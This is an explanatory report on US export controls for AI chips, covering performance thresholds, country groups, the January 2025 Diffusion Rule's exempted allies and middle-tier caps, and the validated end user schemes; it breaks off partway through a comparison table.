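# Export controls on AI chips: exempted allies, middle-tier countries and the location of computing power

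## What do chip export controls restrict, and how do they sort countries?

US export controls on AI chips determine who abroad may obtain the processors that train and run large AI systems, and on what terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and applies them. The controls began in October 2022 as a measure against China, but within a year they also covered countries friendly to the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that exempted 18 allies and capped purchases by most other countries. The Trump administration never enforced that rule, and a November 2026 rule formally removed most of it. The new rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

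All of these regimes use the same legal vocabulary, and most of it is older than AI chips.

### Exports, re-exports and chips made in Taiwan

The Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* defines an export first as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. A re-export takes a controlled item from one foreign country to another, for instance from a warehouse in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016), goods that only pass through a country count as a re-export to their final destination. An in-country transfer is a change of hands within a single foreign country, such as when a Malaysian distributor passes the chips to a Malaysian cloud company. According to the Bureau's *Guidance on reexports*, an American item stays under American rules no matter how many times it is resold.

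Most of the chips at issue are made abroad. Nvidia, the Californian market leader, designs its processors in the United States but has them made in Taiwan. The US government claims authority over these chips under the foreign direct product rule, which treats some foreign goods as if they were American because they were made with American technology.

The rule covers a chip only if it meets two conditions. First, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the chip must be the direct product of listed US technology or software, or be made in a plant that is itself such a product or has a "major component" that is. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing machines. Second, as of the end of 2024, the chip had to be bound for a country in certain groups, or for a company based in an arms-embargoed country, wherever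 that company wanted it delivered.

Very few advanced chips fall outside the production half. The law firm Gibson Dunn notes in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that most advanced chips made anywhere still depend on some US software, technology or equipment. A Taiwanese factory with no American owners or staff may therefore still need Washington's permission to ship a chip to Abu Dhabi. The January 2025 rule extended the destination half to the whole world, and Morrison Foerster says the November 2026 rule kept that reach.

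### Licences, exceptions and presumptions

Most items that fall under US export rules don't need a licence. A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction that the rules would otherwise forbid, and the seller has to apply for it. A licence exception is a standing permission that lets a seller ship without applying if the deal meets the published conditions.

BIS reviews licence applications under a policy announced in advance. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse, while under a presumption of denial they refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. The presumption doesn't determine how quickly officials decide. The Emirates formally had a presumption of approval from late 2023, yet Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, describes months of negotiation before Washington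 granted some of the licences.

Whether an export needs a licence also depends on the buyer and the use. An export to a country that normally requires no licence can still need one, for example if the buyer is on the Entity List, the US register of restricted companies and persons, or if the seller has reason to know that the buyer works on weapons proliferation.

### How the rules measure a chip

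BIS does not list forbidden products by name. It draws a line by performance, in a unit called total processing performance, or TPP. The definition comes from the rule of October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these steps make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count each step as two operations. TPP is therefore the data sheet's figure for trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each input number. This puts chips that do many low-precision calculations on the same scale as chips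 that do fewer high-precision ones. For example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, its highest score counts.

The rule counts only dense operations, but manufacturers often publish figures that assume sparsity, a shortcut that exploits zeros in the network. NVIDIA's specifications for the H100, a chip of the generation before the B200, list 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. NVIDIA says sparsity doubles throughput, so the dense figure is half that, 1,979 trillion. Multiplying this by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832.

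The TPP of the newer B200 can be calculated from NVIDIA's rating for a system of eight, which is 72,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second. That is 9,000 trillion per chip, and multiplying by 4 gives a TPP of 36,000. The 8-bit figure in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*, 4,500 trillion, gives the same result. One B200 therefore counts as much as about 2.3 H100s. The number of chips that any TPP quota allows falls as the chips get faster.

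The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. Chips at or above the threshold are classified under 3A090.a, and computers and assemblies that contain them under 4A090. Buyers could get round a limit on TPP alone by wiring together a larger number of smaller chips, so in 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a second measure, performance density. This is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern, non-planar transistors. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls under 3A090.a if its performance density is 5.92 or more.

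Somewhat weaker data-centre chips are classified separately, as 3A090.b. The 2023 rule let sellers ship these under a licence exception, with advance notice to BIS if the chips were going to China or another arms-embargoed country. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside 3A090 entirely if their total processing performance is below 4,800, which exempts most gaming hardware.

### Country groups and the headquarters test

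BIS sorted countries using its existing lists. Group D:1 holds countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile proliferation concerns, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo. A country can be in several groups, and China is in all three. The law firm Covington counted 23 countries in D:5 in January 2025, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. Gibson Dunn's list from the same month differs by including Cyprus and omitting Nicaragua. The chip rules treat Macau like a D:5 country and Hong Kong as part of China.

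Two further lists, A:5 and A:6, contain closer partners. Countries on either list are exempt from the licence requirement that a D listing would otherwise bring. Israel is in both D:4 and A:6, so it remained exempt.

If the rules sorted only by destination, a Chinese company could avoid them by opening a subsidiary in a country where shipments need no licence and ordering the chips there. The headquarters test prevents this. Since 2023, sellers have needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent is based in Macau or a D:5 country.

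Suppose that at the end of 2024 two firms each order a server with eight H100s for the same business park in Singapore. Singaporean investors own one firm, and its supplier needs no licence. The other firm is a subsidiary of a company in Beijing. It counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if there are holding companies in between, so its supplier needs a licence that BIS will presumably refuse. The requirement applies only when the seller has "knowledge" that the chips are meant for such a firm, so a firm can evade it by hiding its owner well. Winter-Levy reports that US officials worried about Chinese institutions doing this by building data centres abroad under shell companies.

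In 2024 the location of a buyer's headquarters could only count against it, so an American company that wanted to put H100s in Abu Dhabi needed a licence like any other buyer. The rules of 2025 and 2026 gave firms with an American headquarters easier terms in some places.

### From one country to many, 2022 to 2024

The October 2022 rule covered chips bound for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified it by citing China's military modernisation and surveillance programmes. A year later, BIS gave reasons for going further. Some chips below the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones, and Chinese companies were getting access to controlled chips by buying them through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China.

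The October 2023 rule, which took effect on 17 November, introduced new performance measures, a headquarters test and a much longer list of countries. It required licences for exports to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for partners in A:5 and A:6. This added the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. The stated aim was to block diversion through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties to the PRC" (China).

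BIS borrowed the D:4 list to deal with chip diversion, but the list is a slightly odd fit because the Gulf states are on it over missiles. Exports to Malaysia and Singapore, which are on neither D list, needed no licence based on destination until BIS added the two countries in November 2026, citing diversion risk. A country's position under the 2023 rule therefore mostly reflects which older list it was on, and is poor evidence of how likely Washington thought it was to pass chips on.

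BIS made several smaller revisions in 2024. The most consequential came in October, when it opened its validated end user programme to data centres. A validated end user is a company that BIS has vetted and approved in advance, so that suppliers can ship to it without a new licence each time. Gibson Dunn describes the purpose as supplying data centres in places that raise no security or foreign policy concerns. The programme was of little use to a company in Malaysia or Poland, whose suppliers needed no licence anyway, but it could spare companies in the Gulf from case-by-case negotiation. The January 2025 rule then split the programme into two versions.

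### The baseline at the end of 2024

For the most powerful data-centre chips, the rules in force on the last day of 2024 came down to this:

| Where the chips will stand | Buyer and ultimate parent based outside D:5 and Macau | Buyer or ultimate parent based in D:5 or Macau |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the D lists, or in A:5 or A:6 (e.g. Germany, Poland, India, Israel, Singapore, Brazil) | No licence | Licence, presumption of denial |
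| In D:1 or D:4 but not D:5 (e.g. the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam) | Licence, presumption of approval | Licence, presumption of denial |
| In D:5, or Macau (e.g. China, Russia, Iran) | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial |

Most countries were in the top row, including the 18 allies that were later exempted, the rest of the European Union, Switzerland, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and nearly all of Latin America. The January 2025 exemption therefore gave France and Japan roughly what they already had, while Poland, India and Brazil, which had been buying without a licence, now faced a cap. The Emirates had needed licences for more than a year, so a published quota was not obviously worse for them.

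### Why not just rent?

A company in Jakarta can open an account with an American cloud provider and run its models on H100s in Virginia. No chip crosses a border, so the definitions of export, re-export and transfer do not apply. The 2023 rule placed no general licence requirement on renting; BIS only asked cloud companies what further rules might be workable. Gibson Dunn calls renting by customers from countries like China a "significant loophole", and the November 2026 rule now limits it. For other customers, renting is ordinary business and spares them the cost of a building and power supply.

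Governments care where AI data centres are built partly because location affects who controls them. According to Winter-Levy, US officials want the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control of the means to develop and run the most capable systems. Other governments can reason the same way. A data centre is subject to the law of the country where it stands, and that state can inspect it or, in an emergency, commandeer it. A customer abroad relies on a contract, which the provider can end by choice or on its government's orders. A health ministry or an army that wants to run models on its own records therefore has an obvious reason to prefer a data centre at home. The host country also gets the investment.

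It is less clear how much independence the hardware gives a country. If an American company owns the data centre, that company controls access to the computers, even though they are in the host country. If a local company owns it, the company still needs Washington's consent to get the next generation of chips, and that consent can come with conditions. The Emirati firm G42 removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies to get Nvidia chips. Most governments never face this choice. Winter-Levy expected even the January 2025 caps to matter mainly to the few countries with the ambition and the means to build large AI data centres.

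## Which states did the United States exempt in January 2025, and why?

The January 2025 rule, which most commentators call the Diffusion Rule, is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world, but exempted buyers in a short list of places. The list is in a supplement to the regulations, and CustomsMobile's copy, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), includes the United States itself and 18 other places. Twelve are in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain and four Nordic countries (Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden). The other six are Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan.

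Winter-Levy sorts the exempt states into Five Eyes partners, states with key roles in the AI supply chain, and close NATO allies. The Five Eyes partners, which share intelligence with the United States, are Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the supply chain, Taiwan makes most of the advanced processors, South Korea makes most of the fast memory used with them, and the Netherlands and Japan make much of the machinery used in chip factories. Canada, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands also belong to NATO, as do nine other exempt states: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Spain and Sweden.

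The remaining state, Ireland, fits none of the three groups. It is militarily neutral and outside NATO. The United States may have exempted it for commercial reasons, since several of the largest American technology companies run their European business from Dublin, but this is a guess.

"Ally" is a loose term for the 18 exempted states. The United States has no defence treaty with Ireland or Taiwan, but it has one with the Philippines, which it did not exempt.

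### Who was left out

The membership lists of the EU and NATO show how the rule divided both:

| | Exempted | Not exempted |
|---|---|---|
| EU members (27) | 10: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden | 17: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia |
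| NATO members besides the United States (31) | 12: Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom | 19: Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Turkey |

The middle tier included 19 NATO states, though Winter-Levy put the number at "almost two dozen" on the day the rule was released. *Trump Should Support European AI Allies*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CEPA, counts 17 EU members in the tier. That matches the table, except that Cyprus may belong with the arms-embargoed countries, where Gibson Dunn lists it.

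None of the 13 countries that joined the EU in 2004 or later got an exemption. Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal, which joined earlier, didn't get one either, so the date of joining the EU doesn't fully explain the list. Seniority in NATO explains it even less. The United States exempted Finland and Sweden, NATO's two newest members, but not Iceland, Luxembourg or Portugal, which were founding members.

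Bean lists Switzerland, Israel, Singapore, India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, all outside the two blocs, among the middle-tier countries (*Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*). Mexico was also in the middle tier, despite its border and free-trade agreement with the United States.

### The official grounds

The rule's preamble gives two conditions for exemption. A country's government must have measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology. The country must also have an "ecosystem" that enables and encourages firms to use advanced AI for the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners.

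A few pages later, BIS uses the same list to decide who may receive the most powerful AI models, but words the ecosystem condition differently. There, the firms' use of AI need only be of a kind that "may have significant economic benefits", and BIS omits the common security interests. This may just be careless drafting (the sentence is also missing a word), but it leaves unclear whether a country needed the right foreign policy or a promising AI industry.

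The White House fact sheet closely follows the first wording, citing "robust technology protection regimes" and technology ecosystems aligned with American interests. A senior official gave Taiwan's Central News Agency much the same explanation, according to Taiwan News. Jake Sullivan, then National Security Advisor, focused on location, saying in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule keeps the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and "closely allied countries".

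The most specific account is second-hand. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the think tank CSIS, asked officials how a country got onto the list. In CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a podcast from the day of the release, he reports their answer that, besides being a close ally, a country needed a history of trusted cooperation on sensitive technology and a demonstrated record of limiting smuggling.

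### Do the grounds fit the list?

Cooperation on export controls does not distinguish the 18 exempted states from the rest. Speaking the day after the release, in CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department’s Role in Protecting Critical Technology* (2025), BIS head Alan Estevez praised a coalition of 38 nations that had imposed controls on Russia, more than twice the number Washington exempted. The EU adopted its Russia controls as a bloc, so Poland and Portugal, which were not exempted, took part just as Germany did. Enforcement may still have differed, because EU members enforce export controls through their own national authorities, and some are surely better at it than others. BIS may have known which, but it published nothing to show that it did.

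Smuggling is a better explanation, at least for some countries. Allen calls Turkey a massive source of smuggling to Russia, and Singapore a massive source of smuggling to China. He also says a lot of smuggling has gone through Israel. He does not attribute these examples to officials, and he gives none for Poland, Portugal or Switzerland. BIS saw some risk in the exempted states too, saying in the preamble that some risk remains even when the destination is an ally with a robust export control system.

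The ecosystem condition is the hardest to test. Iceland or Montenegro might fail it because they lack an AI industry, but India, Israel and Switzerland would not. One could explain India's exclusion by its independent foreign policy, and the Emirates' by their ties with China. But a country had to satisfy both conditions and BIS set no threshold for either, so one can find a reason for almost any exclusion after the fact. A country's importance to the chip industry seems to explain several of the inclusions, but it is not one of the stated conditions.

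Poland's exclusion is hard to explain. Poland is a NATO member, it applied the export controls on Russia, and nobody in the administration publicly accused it of leaking chips. The preamble does not discuss individual exclusions. According to GrayCyan's *Poland hopes Trump will reverse Biden-era AI chip restrictions*, Polish deputy minister Dariusz Standerski said the outgoing administration could not give "a specific reason" for Poland's place. Standerski had an interest in saying so, but no American explanation has appeared that contradicts him.

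The list makes more sense as an answer to Sullivan's question of where the largest training clusters should be located. For that, Washington needed only a limited number of countries it trusted with unlimited quantities of chips, not every country it trusted with some. This would explain why the list is short, though not why it includes Spain and excludes Portugal.

### What exemption gave a buyer at home

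The White House wrote that no restrictions applied to sales to the 18 exempted states, which is nearly right. The worldwide licence requirement still covered buyers there, but a new licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), released them from it under certain conditions.

Suppose a French company orders 20,000 H100s for a site near Paris. Nobody has to apply for a licence. The seller tells the company how the chips are classified and obtains a one-time certification from it, as the owner. In it, the company promises not to pass the chips on, without BIS authorisation, to any prohibited user or to a firm based or located outside the 19 listed countries. It also promises not to rent such firms enough computing power to train a closed AI model (one whose developer keeps it private) with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the size at which the rule began to control the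 models themselves. Smaller rentals are allowed. The seller sends the certification to BIS, which is required only for orders above a total processing performance of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s. A written notice goes with each shipment.

The ban on re-exporting chips applied even to trade within the EU's single market. A French company could not sell a large batch of used H100s to a Polish one without US authorisation.

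### What a company could take abroad

AIA covered chips only if the buyer was both located and headquartered in a listed country. To build elsewhere, a company could apply to become a universal validated end user. The application was demanding and came with security requirements, but one approval let the company build data centres anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. It had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) 180 days before chips went to a new site. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that only companies headquartered in one of the 19 countries could apply.

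BIS allowed such a company to place at most 25% of its computing power outside the 19 countries, and at most 7% in any one of those other countries. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

A Dutch cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could put 250,000 of them in middle-tier countries, with at most 70,000 in any one, so it would have to build in at least four countries to use the whole allowance. None of these chips would count against the host country's cap, which was roughly 50,000 H100s for the years 2025 to 2027. One very large foreign company could therefore install more chips in Kenya, to use Allen's example, than all buyers on ordinary licences put together. Because the percentages applied to what a company already owned, a Belgian start-up with 1,000 chips could place only 70 of them in Kenya this way, and in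 practice the American cloud giants benefited most from the privilege.

A company from an exempted state could still apply for ordinary licences abroad if it lacked this status. The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), gives these applications a presumption of approval, but chips licensed this way counted towards the host country's cap.

The location of a company's headquarters mattered even more for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it. A company based in a listed country could receive controlled weights without a licence at a secure site almost anywhere in the world. If a company was based elsewhere, BIS would refuse a licence by default.

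### Why a subsidiary in Dublin was not enough

The AIA license exception used headquarters to decide which buyers were exempt, whereas the older test had used it to decide which were restricted. A buyer in an exempted state qualified only if it and its ultimate parent were based in the 19 countries. The law firm Gibson Dunn calls this approach "nationality-based".

An Indian company's subsidiary in Dublin therefore could not use AIA, although an Irish competitor in the same city could. For anything beyond a small order, the subsidiary needed a licence or its own validated status. Its licence application would also have fallen under two clauses that are hard to reconcile. One gives a presumption of approval to shipments bound for an exempted state, while the other applies the caps to companies whose parent is based in the middle tier.

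BIS justified the worldwide licence requirement partly by reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Those reports don't explain the rule's treatment of subsidiaries with an Indian parent, since the older test already covered those with a Chinese parent. A better clue is BIS's warning, in the rule's guidance to cloud companies, that if a provider helps train a controlled model for a foreign company's American subsidiary, the weights may well end up with the parent abroad. Similarly, a subsidiary in Dublin could send a finished model to its parent in Mumbai within hours, without the chips leaving Ireland.

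### Could a country join?

BIS could have added a country by amending the supplement, but the rule contains no procedure for a government to request this and no standard for judging whether a country has done enough to be added.

A government could negotiate a bigger cap. The supplement's second paragraph is for countries that have given Washington assurances about protecting the chips, and BIS could raise their caps by up to 100%. The White House described the condition as aligning with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. Allen described it more bluntly as agreeing to decouple from China in AI. A company could start the process by asking for more than the cap in its licence application and naming the officials in its government whom Washington should contact.

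None of this led to exemption. AIA and universal status both required a company to be headquartered in a country listed in the first paragraph, so companies from other countries would fail that test even if their governments gave every assurance Washington wanted.

Poland tried diplomacy, and two days after the rule's release the United States agreed to hold further technical and political consultations, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski’s meeting* (2025). CEPA urged the Trump administration to use the Munich Security Conference to announce the promotion of Poland and the Baltic states. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2025), another think tank, proposed keeping the tiers but treating India, Israel and Poland more favourably. In late July 2025 the supplement still listed the original 19 names, and its second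 paragraph was empty. By then the Trump administration had abandoned the rule, so governments had little reason to bargain for a better place in it.

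## How much computing power could a middle-tier country buy under the 2025 rule?

Under the Diffusion Rule, a middle-tier country could have more advanced AI chips than its cap of about 50,000 H100s, because only ordinary licences counted towards the cap. Without using up the cap, a buyer could place a small order that needed no licence or become a national validated end user with a larger allowance of its own. A foreign company with universal status could also build a data centre in the country and rent it out.

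BIS told its officials not to enforce the licence requirements due to take effect on 15 May 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025), so there is no record of how it would have treated a country close to its limit.

### Small orders

A licence exception, Low Processing Performance, let any one buyer import chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million per calendar year, equivalent to 1,699 H100s. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) prices 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, and at that rate a full year's allowance would have cost about $42 million. The White House wrote that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough for the exception, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

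BIS argued that such quantities are well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models, and the arithmetic supports this. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, a fairly typical assumption, 1,699 H100s would need almost five years to reach the rule's 10<sup>26</sup>-operation threshold for controlled models.

A company could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries, because AGORA's copy of the regulations defines the buyer as the ultimate parent that owns the chips. The chips also had to go straight to the buyer, so sales through distributors and resale within a country did not qualify.

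However, BIS set no limit on the number of buyers. Ten unrelated companies in one country could together have imported 807 million TPP by using their full allowances in 2025, 2026 and 2027. That is slightly more than the country cap, and none of it would have counted toward it.

The exception required little paperwork. The buyer had to certify that it was still within its limit, and the seller had to send the certificate to BIS within 30 days of shipping. The seller also had to notify BIS before any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, and the buyer had to report when it had used up the year's allowance. The exception set no security standard for the building housing the chips.

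### Ordinary licences and the country cap

Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for the country reached 790 million TPP, a total for the three years from 2025 to 2027. After that it would apply a policy of denial, which the law firm Perkins Coie takes to mean refusing the application (*BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025)). A country that gave the assurances the US government wanted could get up to twice as much, 1.58 billion TPP or about 100,000 H100s.

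Every middle-tier country had the same basic cap, so India could import no more under it than Malta could. Chips imported before 2025 did not count towards the cap. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that chips below the main performance threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count either.

BIS did not divide a country's cap among companies, so one firm with a large enough order could have taken nearly all of it. Competitors therefore had a reason to apply early. To stop companies from reserving quota they might never use, BIS required applicants to attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract, and would generally license only the quantity in it. The licence would normally last one year, whereas most export licences last four. BIS also promised to publish running totals so buyers could see how much of a country's cap remained.

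A seller had to file a separate application for each capped country and calculate the total TPP of the order. The rule set no standard security requirements for data centres supplied this way, but BIS could attach conditions to an individual licence.

It is less clear whether chips that broke or left the country would still count toward the cap. Harithas reads the cap as a one-off allocation, so a country that had used it up could import nothing more this way until after 2027. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in the rule's preamble that chips would stop counting once they were lost, damaged, resold or no longer working, which suggests that a country could replace them. The regulation itself includes this statement only for national validated end users. For country caps, it requires BIS to add up the chips it licenses and does not mention subtracting any.

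### The cap in chips and megawatts

Because BIS set the cap in TPP, it allowed fewer chips of each new generation. Nvidia's comparison of its processors lists the Blackwell generation at 10,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, which is the speed in its GB200 systems. The B200 version is slightly slower. The B300, from the Blackwell Ultra generation, reaches 15,000 trillion.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within the 790 million cap | Maximum power of the chips alone |
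|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 49,900 | 35 MW |
| B200 | 36,000 | 21,900 | 26 MW |
| GB200 (per Blackwell processor) | 40,000 | 19,750 | 24 MW |
| B300 | 60,000 | 13,200 | 18 MW |

Harithas gets almost the same numbers for the H100, B200 and B300 generations, and projects that if chip performance doubles every 1.9 years, the cap would allow only about 6,400 chips of the kind on sale in 2027. The small-order allowance shrinks in the same way, to about 450 B300s.

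The cap allows 13,200 B300s or 49,900 H100s, which by definition have the same total processing performance (TPP). A buyer who needed a given amount of computing power would need fewer B300s than H100s, and less electricity to run them. Harithas is therefore only partly right to present the cap as becoming more restrictive with time.

Buying B300s would have meant one real loss, in 8-bit computing power, because BIS counts only the bit length at which a chip scores highest. For the B300 that is 4 bits, a precision that Nvidia promotes mainly for running finished models. At 8 bits the B300 is no faster than the Blackwell processor in a GB200. A country that filled its cap with B300s would therefore have had about a third less 8-bit computing power than one that filled it with H100s, which would have made the B300 a poor use of quota for developers that train at 8 bits.

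More importantly, the cap stayed the same for three years while the largest AI data centres kept growing. Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas that serves OpenAI, had about 100,000 GB200 chips and 200 MW of power in December 2025. At 40,000 TPP per chip, that is 4 billion TPP, or five times a country's cap for the whole period. Abilene had 2 kW of power per chip, including cooling and other overhead, so a country that used its whole cap on GB200s would have needed a site of about 40 MW.

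A country that filled its cap with B300s would need less power, about 23 MW before cooling. This estimate uses the 14 kW power draw that NVIDIA lists for a DGX B300, a server with eight of these chips.

A site of this size is small next to Abilene, but it could still train a capable model. BIS wrote that the country allocation would let buyers develop "any AI models short of the frontier". On the same assumptions as before, 49,900 H100s in a single cluster would reach the rule's own threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two months. One company would have needed its country's entire cap to do this, and the leading developers would probably have moved to larger training runs by then.

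### National validated end users

A company that wanted more could apply to become a national validated end user. Approval covered one country, and gave the company an allowance there that rose by the quarter:

| Period | Allowance (million TPP) | In H100s | In B300s | Multiple of the country cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, 1st quarter | 633 | 40,000 | 10,550 | 0.8 |
| 2025, 2nd quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 | 15,800 | 1.2 |
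| 2025, 3rd quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 | 21,100 | 1.6 |
| 2025, 4th quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 26,400 | 2.0 |
| 2026, 1st quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 | 31,650 | 2.4 |
| 2026, 2nd quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 44,800 | 3.4 |
| 2026, 3rd quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | 58,000 | 4.4 |
| 2026, 4th quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 71,200 | 5.4 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 84,400 | 6.4 |

Each figure is the total the company could have installed by that date, so the company could not add one quarter's allowance to the next. The allowance grew eightfold in two years, while the country cap stayed the same.

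The allowance was also separate from the cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's public guidance gives the example of a company whose purchases under ordinary licences at first count against its host country's cap. Once the company becomes a national validated end user, its further purchases count only against its own allowance. Several national validated end users could operate in the same country, each with a full allowance, and one company could hold the status in several countries if it applied separately for each.

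BIS says it set the allowances about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size that developers would need to train the most advanced models. Its forecast looks reasonable when roughly checked against the Abilene cluster, although Abilene was not necessarily the largest of its day. Abilene had 4 billion TPP in December 2025, two and a half times the allowance for that quarter. The allowance would have passed 4 billion in October 2026, ten months later.

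Companies based in the exempted states could also apply for national validated end user status. This mattered for smaller companies, which could place very few chips abroad under the universal scheme's percentage limits. With national status, a Belgian start-up would have had the same allowance in Kenya as a Kenyan company.

### Universal validated end users

The universal scheme set percentages instead of a fixed ceiling in TPP, counting everything owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries.

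Take an American cloud company that owns the equivalent of one million H100s:

- At least 500,000 have to stay in the United States.
- At most 250,000 can go to middle-tier countries.
- At most 70,000 can go to any one of those countries.

If the company uses the full 250,000, it can put another 250,000 in the 18 exempted states. The White House wrote that the 7% limit would likely amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips". A company of this size could place that many only across all middle-tier countries combined. It would have to own nearly 2.9 million H100s to put even 200,000 in one of them.

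The 70,000 chips are 1.4 times the country cap. Any company with more than about 713,000 H100s could have placed more of them in a middle-tier country than the country could import under ordinary licences in three years. Three companies with a million each could have put 210,000 H100s in Malaysia, over four times its cap. Rhodium Group describes partnerships with approved cloud companies as a way for middle-tier countries to get round the limit.

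The ratios restricted a company that wanted to concentrate its growth in one country. Once it had reached the 7% limit in Malaysia, it had to install about 13 H100s elsewhere for each one it added there. The ratios required little change from the industry as a whole. Harithas, using data from SemiAnalysis, puts more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity at the time in the United States, and more than 75% in the United States and the exempted states combined.

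### Security and reporting duties

National and universal validated end users both had to meet a list of 19 requirements, which went far beyond anything in the small-order exception.

Some of the requirements concerned China and the other arms-embargoed countries. The company had to be free of ties to their military and intelligence bodies. It had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based there, and it had to stop depending on equipment that the US telecoms regulator lists as a security risk, which includes Huawei's. It also had to tell the US government about joint ventures with companies from these countries and about nearly all their stakes in it.

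Other requirements concerned the building and its staff. The data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server areas could not have windows. The site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. The company had to vet everyone with unescorted access, keep a chain of custody for chips in transit, and report any theft or loss within 30 days. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet the main standards for buildings, cybersecurity and staff.

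BIS also restricted how the company used the chips. Without permission, the company could not train a model above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in a middle-tier country, or anywhere for a customer based in one. It could run such models for customers there, and it could fine-tune them (train them further for a particular purpose) if the fine-tuning took no more than 25% of the original training operations.

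Every January and July, the company had to send BIS an inventory of the chips it had received. About two weeks later, on 1 February and 1 August, it had to send a fuller account of its chips at each site. It had to keep records for five years and allow BIS to inspect them on site. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed validated status.

### Foreign and local owners

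A Malaysian company that wanted to run 70,000 H100s near Kuala Lumpur could not do so under ordinary licences, because the order would exceed the whole country's cap. The American cloud company with a million H100s could run the same number there if it had universal status. In this sense, the rule favoured foreign-owned computing power over locally owned computing power.

With national status the comparison changes. The Malaysian company's allowance would have passed 70,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and reached 320,000 in 2027. To match that in Malaysia, a universal validated end user would have had to own almost 4.6 million H100s worldwide. On quantity alone, the national scheme was the more generous of the two for all but the very largest companies. How far the rule favoured foreign owners therefore depends on how hard national status would have been to get, and here the terms were less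 equal:

| | Universal status | National status |
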